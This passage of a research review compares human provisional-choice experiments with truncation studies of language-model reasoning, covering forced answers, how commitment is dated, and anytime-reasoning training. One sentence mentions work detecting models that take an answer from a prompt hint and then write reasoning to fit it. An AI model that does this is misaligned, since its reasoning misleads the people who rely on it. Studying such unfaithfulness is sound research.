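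| 7 | 40 | 80.9% | 65.4% | $10.07 | $10.39 |

When the payment moment was hidden, subjects missed the best option more often in all six treatments, and the reservation level was lower in four. Both results broadly match the model's predictions, but the time limit could also have caused them. Caplin and colleagues therefore reran the ordinary version with 29 subjects and a two-minute limit. Averaged over the treatments, subjects missed the best option 33.7% of the time without a limit, 39.5% with one, and 43.6% with both the limit and the hidden payment moment. The limit seems to account for somewhat more than half of the total increase, though the comparison is rough because each version had different subjects.

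The prediction that the level falls during a round did worse. Suppose a subject stops with one option after 20 seconds and, in another round, keeps searching after finding a different option at 40 seconds. If the level falls over time, the option the subject stopped with must be the better one. If the stop came later than the continuation, a falling level would not imply which option is better, but a fixed level would still require it to be the one the subject stopped with.

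The fixed-level model was wrong in 24% of its comparisons, and the falling-level model in 32%. If levels had fallen, the fixed-level model's errors should have been concentrated among the comparisons that only it makes. Instead, those comparisons were more reliable than the rest. Caplin and colleagues conclude that subjects may have satisficed as Simon originally proposed, using a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, without adjusting it to the incentives of this experiment.

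Caplin and Dean argue that the payment rule did not distort behaviour much. They compared the distributions of final choices from 60 menus and found a significant difference in 12. But chance alone would produce only about three at the 5% level, so the rule, or the time limit that came with it, had some effect on what people chose.

### Later experiments with the same payment rule

Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, used the method to find people who did not understand a game. Eight students had earlier each chosen a whole number from 1 to 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average of their eight numbers. New subjects won $10 if they came closer to that target than the eight had. Sixty of them could change their number freely for 180 seconds, and the number they had selected at a randomly chosen second counted.

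Choosing above 64 makes no sense in this game, because 64 does at least as well whatever the others choose. Agranov and colleagues classed subjects as naive if they had a number above 64 selected 40 seconds or more into the task, and 46.7% did. Final choices alone would have identified only about 10%. Some subjects tried numbers across much of the range before finishing at 33, which looks like the product of careful reasoning because it is two-thirds of 50. Naive subjects changed their number 51 times on average, compared with 9 times for the rest.

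The payment rule may have caused some of this switching. A person unsure of the answer may divide the time among several numbers, even though staying with the most promising one would pay better. Agranov and colleagues could not rule this out, but the classification does not depend on how often people switched.

They also checked directly whether recording provisional choices changed them. Separate groups played with an ordinary deadline of 30 or 180 seconds and were paid only for their final number. At 30 seconds, the average number was 41.7 under the random payment rule and 42.8 with the ordinary deadline. At 180 seconds, the averages were 36.7 and 36.4. In this game, at least, provisional choices were a good guide to what people would choose if they had to stop at that moment.

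Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, applied the rule to a well-known bias in consumer choice. People become more likely to choose a product when a seller adds a similar but clearly worse one, called a decoy. Participants had 20 seconds to find the cheapest petrol per litre among several offers, and their pay depended on which offer they had selected at a randomly chosen second. In an experiment with 111 people, the product that the decoy resembled gained an advantage of about 25 percentage points in the first seconds, which then shrank almost to nothing. In another experiment, with 198 people, about a third of the peak advantage remained at the end.

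Most of the decline came from people who revised an early choice, but part of it came from participants who made their first selection later and were less susceptible to the decoy. The average curve therefore reflected both changes of mind and changes in who had answered. Gaudeul and Crosetto could separate the two only because they had each participant's sequence of selections.

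## How answers are forced and how commitment is dated

A researcher who wants a sequence of answers like Gaudeul and Crosetto's from a language model must ask for each answer separately. Researchers agree on the basic method but differ in the details. They also use "commitment" for several different points in a trace, so two studies can date the same change of answer differently.

### The procedure

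A researcher builds an answer trajectory in these steps:

1. Give the model a problem and let it write a full trace and a final answer.
2. Divide the trace into sentences, or into blocks with a fixed number of tokens.
3. Keep everything up to the end of one sentence or block and drop the rest.
4. Close the reasoning with the marker that the model itself uses.
5. Add a cue that calls for an answer.
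6. Record the answer, then return to step 3 and keep a longer prefix.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) let a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write up to 4,096 tokens on each competition mathematics problem. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far, closed it in the copy, added "Final Answer:" and let the model write at most 48 more tokens. Datta and colleagues cut the reasoning after every sentence and also included the answer the model gave with no reasoning, so a trace of nine sentences yielded ten answers.

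### How the choices affect the data

Cutting a chain of thought at sentence ends keeps each statement complete, but sentences vary in length. Cutting it into blocks of equal length makes it easier to compare how much computation the model has used, but a cut may fall in the middle of a number. Neither method shows exactly where the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut at sentence ends and point out that a model may settle on an answer partway through a sentence.

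The spacing of the cuts also affects how many changes of answer a researcher sees. Zhou and colleagues checked 240 traces for cases in which the model had the correct answer early on and finished with a wrong one. They found five with cuts every 1,024 tokens, five with cuts every 512, and seven with cuts every 256. An answer that appears and disappears between two cuts is missed, so adding cuts can raise the count of switches but never lower it. However, each added cut requires more computation. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, cut every 30 tokens and draw five answers at each cut, so a trace of 300 tokens requires about 50 extra answers.

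The cue determines how much more thinking the model can do before it answers. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues tell the model to use a fixed answer format and write the start of the answer themselves, so that the next token should be an option letter. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, append an instruction that begins "Stop reasoning now" and allow up to 64 tokens, which is enough for a model to keep reasoning inside its answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) calls this reasoning leakage and finds it in several models after their reasoning is forced to end. When this happens, the forced answer reflects both the prefix and the extra reasoning.

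*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* limits this problem by allowing only 16 tokens at intermediate cuts and excluding responses in which the model resumes reasoning. But the excluded responses probably come mostly from cuts where the model was not ready to answer, so the remaining data may overstate its readiness.

The cue also produces answers that the model would not otherwise give. When Zhou and colleagues cut traces at 160 places and left out the cue, the model gave no answer in 69% of cases. In the other cases, the answers with and without the cue were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. Scalena and colleagues describe the cue as a soft intervention because it pushes the model to settle on an answer it might have gone on considering.

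Cutting off the reasoning can also lead the model to give a partial result as its answer. Suppose a model is adding two four-digit numbers and the prefix ends just after the tens column. The text then ends with one digit of the sum, and the model may repeat that digit when asked for a final answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* offers this as one reason why a model that can answer correctly with no reasoning may answer wrongly after a few sentences of reasoning. A wrong forced answer therefore doesn't prove that the model had lost the information needed for the right one.

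Researchers then have to choose how to read the answer. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, which makes trajectories easy to reproduce, but it hides any change in probabilities that leaves the most likely answer the same. If the probability of D falls from 90% to 51% and that of A rises from 10% to 49%, the greedy answer is D both times.

Sampling can reveal this shift if the researcher draws several answers at each cut. A single draw at each cut can show switches even when the model's probabilities haven't changed. If a model gives D with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4 at every cut, two successive draws will differ 48% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that sampling instead of decoding greedily changed the accuracy of forced answers by only 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that sampling has little effect on the average accuracy curve, but it can still make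 individual trajectories much more erratic.

Reading the option probabilities directly avoids sampling noise and shows how strongly the model favours each option. Datta and colleagues do this for multiple-choice questions and for problems whose answer is a single token. The method is harder to use with longer answers because different answers can begin with the same token. If a model handles numbers digit by digit, 107 and 109 both begin with the token "1", so a high probability for that token doesn't show which number the model favours. Scalena and colleagues discard traces in which a different intermediate answer begins with the same token as the final one, which happens in about 9% of cases on average.

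Open-ended answers also require a rule for when two answers count as the same. Datta and colleagues include a task in which the model writes a search query, and they treat two queries as the same if their similarity score is at least 0.9. Under this rule, a query could change slightly at each step without any change counting as a switch, yet end up quite different from the original.

Finally, the choice of traces affects the average date of commitment. To study cases where reasoning helps, Scalena and colleagues drop every trace in which the model is right with no reasoning, as well as traces that add little to its confidence. Datta and colleagues keep the traces whose answer never changes, which make up a large share of their multiple-choice data. The average date of commitment will therefore tend to be later in a sample like Scalena and colleagues', even if the models behave identically.

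### When a token cap ends the trace

Most experiments limit how many tokens a model may write. If a trace reaches the limit and nobody forces an answer, the researcher has no provisional choice to record. Counting such a trace as a choice, even a wrong one, is a mistake.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case in which this mistake nearly reversed a finding. Jo told the model Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive, because the car must be there, but the model usually recommends walking. Jo tested whether a reasoning trace would correct the error, using five different sets of background instructions.

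In the first run, each response was limited to 1,024 tokens. The model recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 45–95% of responses with reasoning on, depending on the instructions, and in 85–100% with reasoning off. Of the reasoning responses, 35 contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the limit in the middle of the trace. These truncated responses made reasoning appear to help because they lowered the share of wrong answers without adding any right ones. Jo reran the reasoning responses with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which none of them reached, and the model recommended walking in 85–100% of them, the same range as with reasoning off.

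Zhou and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they took 12 points where a model had the correct answer but later finished with a wrong one, and generated 16 new continuations from each. Only 16% of the continuations ended correctly, but 76% reached the length cap without giving an answer. In a later test from the same points that forced an answer at the cap, about half ended correctly.

The human experiment avoided this gap, because a subject who ran out of time still had an option selected.

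### Dating commitment in one trajectory

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a trace of nine sentences. Forcing an answer before the first sentence and after each one gives this trajectory:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | D | D | A | D | D | D |

The final answer is D, but the model's commitment to it has several possible dates:

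| Definition of commitment | Step | Sentences still to come |
|---|---|---|
| First match with the final answer | 4 | 5 |
| First correct answer, if D is correct | 4 | 5 |
| Answer held for two steps | 5 | 4 |
| Last switch | 7 | 2 |
| Answer held for three steps | 9 | 0 |

If everything after commitment counts as waste, more than half of this trace is wasted under the first definition and none of it under the last.

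Shen and colleagues date commitment to the first match with the final answer, a definition that works without an answer key. They want to detect models that take an answer from a hint in the prompt and then write reasoning to fit it. At each cut they sample five answers, and the first cut where at least four match the final answer counts as the point of commitment. They acknowledge that a single noisy prefix can shift the date. In the example, the model could have produced D at step 4 by chance, and the definition would ignore the A that came afterwards.

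Parekh and Goyal use the first correct answer, because they want to train models to stop once the right answer is available. If *T* is the number of steps and *c* is the first step with a correct forced answer, they measure the superfluous share of the trace as

(*T* − *c*) / (*T* − 1).

If D is correct, the superfluous share is (9 − 4)/8, or 62.5%. If B is correct, commitment is dated to the very start and almost the whole trace counts as superfluous, even though the later sentences led the model to abandon B and finish with a wrong answer. If the model never gives the correct answer, Parekh and Goyal set the share to zero by convention, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that every sentence was useful.

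Datta and colleagues use the last switch. They define its index as

*t*\* = max { *i* : *A<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *A<sub>i+1</sub>* },

where *A<sub>i</sub>* is the forced answer at step *i*, and set it to −1 if the answer never changes. In the example, *t*\* is 6, because the answers at steps 6 and 7 differ and all later ones agree. The index marks the last step before the change, so the new answer first appears at step 7. Anyone comparing dates across studies needs to allow for this difference of one step.

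*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also requires the answer to be correct, and dates commitment to the first cut from which every forced answer is correct. By this measure, the model commits at step 7 if D is correct and never commits if any other option is correct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes a similar measure based on probabilities, the point after which the probability of the model's eventual action stays above 0.8. This point can come later than the last switch, because an answer can remain the most likely one at 60% for a long time.

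Scalena and colleagues date commitment to the step with the largest jump in confidence. This is the step where *p<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i−1</sub>* is greatest, with *p<sub>i</sub>* being the probability of the model's most likely first answer token at step *i*. Finding it requires these probabilities, which the letters in the example don't provide. Suppose confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.75 at step 4, drops to 0.50 at step 6 and recovers to 0.80 at step 7. The largest jump is then at step 4. If confidence had dropped to 0.30 at step 6, the largest jump would be at step 7.

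Every trace has a largest jump in confidence, even one in which confidence climbs almost evenly. Scalena and colleagues therefore checked how sharp the jumps were and found that in one model the largest was typically more than four times the size of the next. The largest jump marks commitment to the final answer only if it also leads to that answer. It did in the traces they kept, but the definition does not guarantee this.

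Every definition above except the first correct answer requires the whole trace. Datta and colleagues use a rule called hold-for-*k* to date a change while the model is still writing. The rule accepts a new answer only once the model has given it at *k* consecutive steps, and keeps the previously accepted answer until then. With *k* = 2, it accepts B at step 1 and D at step 5, and never accepts C or A. With *k* = 3, it does not accept D until step 9, and with *k* = 4 it would accept nothing.

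Hold-for-2 dates the change to step 5, two steps before D is stable, because it ignores the A at step 6. Datta and colleagues designed it to do this. The example contains two transient flips, which they define as departures from an answer that last at most three steps before the answer returns. They regard most such flips as noise.

The smoothing is reasonable if the aim is to save tokens, but it removes the evidence needed to test for sequential search. In the original trajectory, the model returns to B after C and to D after A, which a sequential searcher could not do. The smoothed trajectory is B followed by D, which fits sequential search. Researchers testing how a model searches should therefore keep the original answers and sample repeatedly to find out which flips are noise.

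### Available, stable, and proof against further reasoning

In the example, D is available (the model can produce it when asked) from step 4 and stable from step 7. Neither fact shows whether the model would still answer D if it continued from step 7 again, since a different continuation might lead to A.

An answer is proof against further reasoning if new continuations rarely lose it. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues compare two probabilities at the same cut:

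- *π<sub>t</sub>*, the stop-now accuracy, is the probability that the answer forced at step *t* is correct.
- *Φ<sub>t</sub>*, the finish accuracy, is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues from step *t*.

They call these the commitment and the verdict, though "commitment" already has several meanings. They estimate the stop-now accuracy by forcing an answer from the prefix, and the finish accuracy by letting the model continue several times from the same prefix and counting how often it ends up right. If the stop-now accuracy is 90% and the finish accuracy is 70%, stopping would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, and if the figures are reversed, it would lower accuracy by the same amount.

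The two probabilities differed widely in one of their experiments. At 90 points where the model had the correct answer, they inserted into its reasoning a sentence that announced an error and presented a wrong answer as correct. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% repeated the inserted answer. But when the model was free to continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

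A forced answer can depend heavily on the last sentence of the prefix, even when that sentence has almost no effect on the final answer. This is a problem for the analogy with provisional choice. A person who switches from an $11 option to a $6 option has presumably misjudged one of them, but a model whose forced answer switches may only be repeating a suggestion that it would have dropped a few sentences later.

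The date of commitment also doesn't show whether the reasoning was good. Parekh and Goyal distinguish whether a model keeps writing after its answer is available, whether its written steps support the answer, and whether those steps caused it. The date bears only on the first of these. A model may write a valid proof and then restate it at length, or it may give a short, bad argument and stop promptly.

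### Comparison with the human experiment

| | Caplin and colleagues' subjects | Truncated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional choice | An option that stays selected on the screen | An answer that the model produces at the cut |
| Record | Every change of selection | Only changes that show up from one cut to the next |
| Payment | The value of the option selected at a random moment | None |
| Options | A menu of 10, 20 or 40 | A few listed options, or any answer at all |
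| Values | Known to the experimenters | Usually only right or wrong |
| Interruption | Subjects know that a random moment counts, and may search less | The trace is complete before the researcher cuts it |

When a question has no fixed set of possible answers, a researcher learns of a candidate only when the model produces it, and can't tell how many others the model failed to consider.

Interruption is less likely to distort a model's choices than a human subject's. Human subjects who don't know which moment will determine their payment could lower their reservation level. An ordinary truncation experiment can't have this effect, because the model finished its reasoning before the cut was made and could not have anticipated it.

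The drawback is that training doesn't reward the model for answering well when its trace is cut off. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards the final answer after a complete trace. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* that earlier training methods counted a trace that ran past the limit as a failure. A model's forced answers may therefore be worse than its partial traces would allow.

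### What could stand in for payment

Researchers can warn the model that time is short, but the warning can change the reasoning they want to observe. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* compares hard interruptions, which end the reasoning outright, with soft ones, which tell the model to hurry. After a soft interruption, models often "panic", rushing to wrap up unfinished reasoning and becoming much less accurate. This happened in 52.8% of cases with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and in 30.7% with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Under hard interruptions, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reasoning the models had been allowed.

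Another option is to reward correct early answers during training. Qi and colleagues wanted models that could stop at any moment and still give the best answer available, so that a busy online service could cut reasoning short. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the model wrote eight traces of up to 8,000 tokens for each. They cut each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, forced four answers at each cut, and rewarded the correct ones. If a trace ended before a cut, they used the whole trace.

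If *b<sub>j</sub>* is one of these thinking budgets, *P<sub>j</sub>* is its probability, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the average reward of the answers at that cut, the training maximizes the expected value of

∑<sub>*j*</sub> *P<sub>j</sub>* *r<sub>j</sub>*.

The expected payment in the human experiment has the same form, where *P<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the computer draws moment *j* and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the value of the option selected at that moment. Both schemes reward having a good answer as early as possible. If the four budgets are equally likely, a trace that supports the correct answer from 4,000 tokens onward has an expected reward of 3/4, and a trace that supports it only at 8,000 has an expected reward of 1/4. Training on final answers alone would reward both traces equally.

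The two incentives also weaken in the same way. Tokens between 4,000 and 6,000 can improve the answers only at the last two cuts, so at most half of the total reward depends on them. Tokens after 6,000 can affect only a quarter of it. Likewise, further search becomes less likely to affect a human subject's payment. People have a reason to stop early because they find search tiring, whereas this training does not directly penalize the model for using more tokens. The training may still change which methods the model tries.

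Suppose a model can solve a problem by either of two methods. A quick method gives the right answer by 2,000 tokens with probability 0.4, and more reasoning doesn't improve it. A thorough method gives nothing useful before 8,000 tokens but is then right with probability 0.9. Training that rewards only the final answer therefore favors the thorough method. Now suppose training instead cuts reasoning off at one of four equally likely budgets, all at least 2,000 tokens but only one as long as 8,000. The quick method's expected reward is still 0.4, while the thorough method's falls to 0.9/4, or about 0.23. The model would learn to use the quick method, even though the thorough one is more accurate when given enough tokens.

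Qi and colleagues argue that training for random budgets should also improve final performance. With an ideal answering procedure, a longer prefix never scores worse than a shorter one, so a model's average score over all budgets is a lower bound on its final score. But raising that bound does not necessarily raise the final score. In the example, switching from the thorough method to the quick one raises the average score from 0.23 to 0.4 but lowers the final score from 0.9 to 0.4.

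This did not happen in their experiments. Models trained with equally likely budgets did best at small budgets, and at 8,000 tokens they did about as well as models trained only at the full budget. All of them beat a standard training method at every budget. The models trained only at the full budget had no random cuts, so other changes to the training must have contributed to the improvement. The results also cover only accuracy. Two equally accurate models can try candidate answers in different orders, and the economists' tests examine that order.

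The models whose reasoning was trained only at the full budget may be the most useful for studying provisional choice. Qi and colleagues reward the reasoning and the answering separately. For these models, they rewarded the reasoning only for answers at 8,000 tokens but still trained the answering equally on all four cuts. Training therefore rewarded the model for getting the best answer out of an unfinished trace, but did not directly reward it for reasoning differently in case of a cut. Caplin and colleagues could not separate the incentives for searching and selecting, because their subjects did both under the same payment rule.

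The separation is also incomplete in the model, because the same network both reasons and answers, and training it to answer may change how it reasons. The reward also treats all wrong answers alike. If the options differ in value, a researcher could instead reward the model in proportion to the value of the option it chooses when its reasoning is cut off.

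## Truncation experiments: when the answer settles

On some tasks, a model forced to answer before it starts reasoning gives the same answer as it does after it finishes, while on others its answer keeps changing until near the end. Published results vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers have included different traces in their analyses and defined the point of commitment differently.

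### Eight tasks in 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 short traces per question and forced an answer after every sentence. For each task they then calculated, roughly speaking, the average share of forced answers that differed from the answer after the full trace.

| Task | Forced answers that differ from the final one | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
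|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 44% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 26% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 12% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 12% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 5% | 88% | 90% |
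| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. On the three science sets, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

Some of this difference reflects how easy the questions were. The model got 96% of ARC Easy right with no reasoning, so a trace could hardly improve on its first answer. But answers also changed on tasks where reasoning barely helped. On LogiQA, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, yet more than a quarter of forced answers differed from the final one. Excluding changes between two wrong options, the reasoning must have changed almost as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On HellaSwag, it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

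### One headline figure, four different tasks

In April 2026, Datta and colleagues reported similar tests on reasoning models, whose traces often exceed a thousand tokens. In their best-known result, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last switch.

Both figures are averages over four very different tasks. The model had to answer four-option multiple-choice questions, solve mathematics problems with very short answers, write a search query, or pick one tool from a list. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results for each task. The smoothed figures use the hold-for-*k* rule, which ignores brief changes of answer.

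| Task | Questions | Traces with a switch, raw / smoothed | Switches per trace, raw / smoothed | Tokens after the last switch, raw | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41.4% / 33.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 (35.7%) | 867 (43.1%) |
| Mathematics | 500 | 80.6% / 76.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 (42.6%) | 1,193 (51.8%) |
| Search query | 1,000 | 46.5% / 37.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 (64.7%) | 107 (44.7%) |
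| Tool selection | 1,000 | 2.3% / 1.2% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 (41.3%) | 856 (56.6%) |

The answer changes on about four in five mathematics problems and on almost no tool-selection questions. The tool-selection questions sharply lower the overall figure. Without them, about 51% of traces contain a switch, or 43% after smoothing.

The headline figures also seem to come from the smoothed data. If we weight each task by its number of questions, the smoothed shares average 31% and the raw shares 37%. The four smoothed tails average 756 tokens, close to the reported 760, while the raw tails average 549.

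The tail lengths evidently leave out traces that never switch answers. On tool selection, about 98% of traces never switch, and counting each of those as one long tail would bring the average share close to 100%. The average given is 41%, and it covers only about 23 traces.

Smoothing generally lengthens the tail because it removes late, brief flips. But on search queries it shortened the tail, probably because the smoothing rule is slow to accept a new answer. That delay matters more when the whole trace is only about 230 tokens long.

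Other models show the same contrast between multiple-choice questions and mathematics. The next table uses raw trajectories, except where it also gives the smoothed number of switches. Users can set GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort, and Datta and colleagues tested two settings.

| Model | Multiple choice: no switch | Multiple choice: tokens after the last switch | Mathematics: no switch | Mathematics: switches, raw / smoothed | Mathematics: tokens after the last switch |
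|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 555 (35.7%) | 19.4% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 (42.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 663 (35.9%) | 20.8% | 9.26 / 1.74 | 1,280 (45.8%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4% | 610 (35.4%) | 18.2% | 8.77 / 1.80 | 1,272 (50.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 642 (40.1%) | 31.2% | 6.75 / 1.06 | 1,204 (50.5%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56.1% | 584 (47.0%) | 9.9% | 13.02 / 2.35 | 824 (39.5%) |
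| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 50.3% | 284 (35.7%) | 8.0% | 13.83 / 2.72 | 307 (25.4%) |

Across these models, the share of traces with no switch ranged from 54% to 88% for search queries and from 87% to 99% for tool selection. Larger models did not consistently switch less.

These differences between tasks may partly reflect the number of possible answers. A model that is guessing will repeat an answer by chance more often when it chooses among four letters than when it could give any number.

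### Harder questions

Datta and colleagues also used three much harder sets. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond contain expert-level academic questions, and AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | No switch, raw | Switches per trace, raw / smoothed | Tokens after the last switch, raw | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
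| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 10.8 / 1.3 | 1,186 (49.9%) | 1,765 (67.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 10.9 / 1.5 | 1,608 (45.7%) | 2,259 (59.8%) |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 14.3 / 2.1 | 660 (16.4%) | 1,654 (32.9%) |

They summarize these results by saying that roughly 32–67% of reasoning tokens come after the last switch. That range is smoothed, and the raw range is 16–50%. On AIME, the raw answer kept changing until about 84% of the way through an average trace, but this figure is rough because the contest has only 30 problems a year.

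An unchanging answer need not be correct, as the results for Humanity's Last Exam show. About 39% of traces never switched answers, but only 5% of answers were correct. So at least 34% of traces kept the same wrong answer from the empty prefix to the end.

### A single jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues looked for the step where confidence rises most. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond.

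In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence clustered near its level with no reasoning and its level after the full trace. The largest rise in confidence within a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, over 3,119 traces).

An answer's probability can jump without a sudden advance in the reasoning. Suppose that over three sentences the log-odds of an answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise from −6 to −2, then to 2, then to 6. The probability goes from 0.2% to 12%, then to 88%, then to 99.8%. The middle rise is 6.5 times as large as either of the others, even though each sentence added the same amount of evidence on the log-odds scale. Researchers studying whether reasoning advances in leaps should therefore examine both scales.

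The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4, depending on the benchmark, and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. In every trace that Scalena and colleagues analysed, confidence then stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The wording of the reasoning gave little sign of the jump. Sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before.

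Scalena and colleagues excluded traces from these percentages if the model was already right without reasoning or gained less than 0.5 in confidence. The excluded traces include most of the cases counted in Datta and colleagues' headline figure, in which the answer never changes.

Researchers can summarise the same behaviour with very different figures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 it has the right answer from the start, and on the other 40 it reaches it halfway through the trace. One researcher reports that reasoning changed the answer on 40% of questions. Another drops the 60 easy questions and reports that the model commits at the midpoint. If the second researcher had kept those questions and counted their commitment as step zero, the average commitment point would have been 20% of the way through.

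The filter removes traces in which an intermediate answer differs from the final one but starts with the same token. This affects Gemma 4 in particular. On AIME 2025, the filter removed 57% of Gemma 4's 90 traces, leaving about 39. Because it only removes traces with a different intermediate answer, the remaining sample over-represents those in which the model went straight to its final answer.

Both studies ran gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on competition mathematics, so their results for that model can be compared more directly. Datta and colleagues found that, in traces where the answer switched, the last switch came about 75% of the way through on average. In the other study, the largest rise in confidence came 43–68% of the way through. Some of this gap is expected, because an answer can still flip briefly after that rise.

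### Small models that need every step

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found almost no early answers in Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B, two small, ordinary instruction-following models that write a short solution when asked. Garcia gave each model 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and stopped the solution after each step to ask for the answer.

| Steps kept | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
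|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Whole solution | 56% | 49% |

Garcia divides accuracy after the first step by accuracy after the whole solution. The ratio is 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one, so fewer than one in twenty correct answers were available after one step. Both ratios are quite uncertain, with intervals reaching 8.8% and 10.0%, because each depends on about four correct first-step answers.

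Garcia ran a separate test to check whether the answers came late only because these models wrote poor solutions. The models were given increasingly long parts of a correct solution. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 5%, 27%, 53% and 77% after one to four steps, and reached 99% with the whole solution. Even when the first one or two steps were correct, the models usually could not get the answer without seeing more of the solution.

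These findings fit those of Datta and colleagues, who found that a large share of answers changed in mathematics. A grade-school problem may need four or five operations in sequence, and a small model apparently cannot do them all without writing them out. The model also tends to stop once it has the result, so little text remains in which the forced answer could stay the same. Reasoning models, by contrast, often go on to check their work.

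### An answer that disappears and returns

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares how versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training do simple addition. One version had learned only from example responses, while the final version had also been trained on preferences and with reinforcement learning.

On 100 sums with two-digit or four-digit numbers, the two versions were right 99% and 98% of the time when they answered without reasoning. Each version was then given traces generated by itself and by the other. Accuracy fell to 17–22% when a trace stopped two-thirds of the way through, and recovered to 89–96% when the reasoning was complete.

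A larger comparison used 77 sums of four-digit or six-digit numbers and three versions of the model, each given traces from all three. Among traces that ended correctly, accuracy followed a U shape of varying depth in every combination. The later training therefore did not remove the dip, but it did improve the traces. In the experiment with 100 sums, complete traces from the final version led to the correct answer 95–96% of the time, compared with 89–91% for the earlier version.

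The dip may come from the model repeating partial results, and it makes any estimate of when the model commits to an answer misleading. If we count from the first correct answer, the model seems to commit before it starts reasoning, and the whole trace looks unnecessary. If we count from the last switch, it seems to commit near the end, and almost the whole trace looks necessary. The model could usually do these sums without written reasoning, and the unfinished working made its answers less accurate.

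### Wrong answers about images

Early settling can also preserve mistakes. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They kept only the multiple-choice questions it got wrong and measured its preference among the options before the reasoning began and after each quarter of it.

They dated commitment to the first of these points at which the eventual wrong option was ahead and stayed ahead. On average across five question sets, 33.8% of the errors had settled by the midpoint.

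The average probabilities suggest that the model settles earlier. Before any reasoning, the correct option had an average probability of 0.285 and the eventual wrong one 0.268. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and on average it stayed ahead. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model settles on the wrong option after the first quarter. That describes the average curve but not most individual traces, since two-thirds of them had not settled at the midpoint. Because there were only five measurements, some traces may also have settled later than recorded.

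The sample contains only errors, so it cannot show whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones. But it does indicate that stopping the model once its answer has settled would keep many wrong answers.

### How long a tail chance would leave

Even if a model's answer switched at random points, some of the trace would usually remain after the last switch. Researchers often treat a long stretch with no change as evidence that the model had settled on an answer, so it helps to know how long a stretch to expect by chance. A simple benchmark, which does not come from any of these studies, gives that length.

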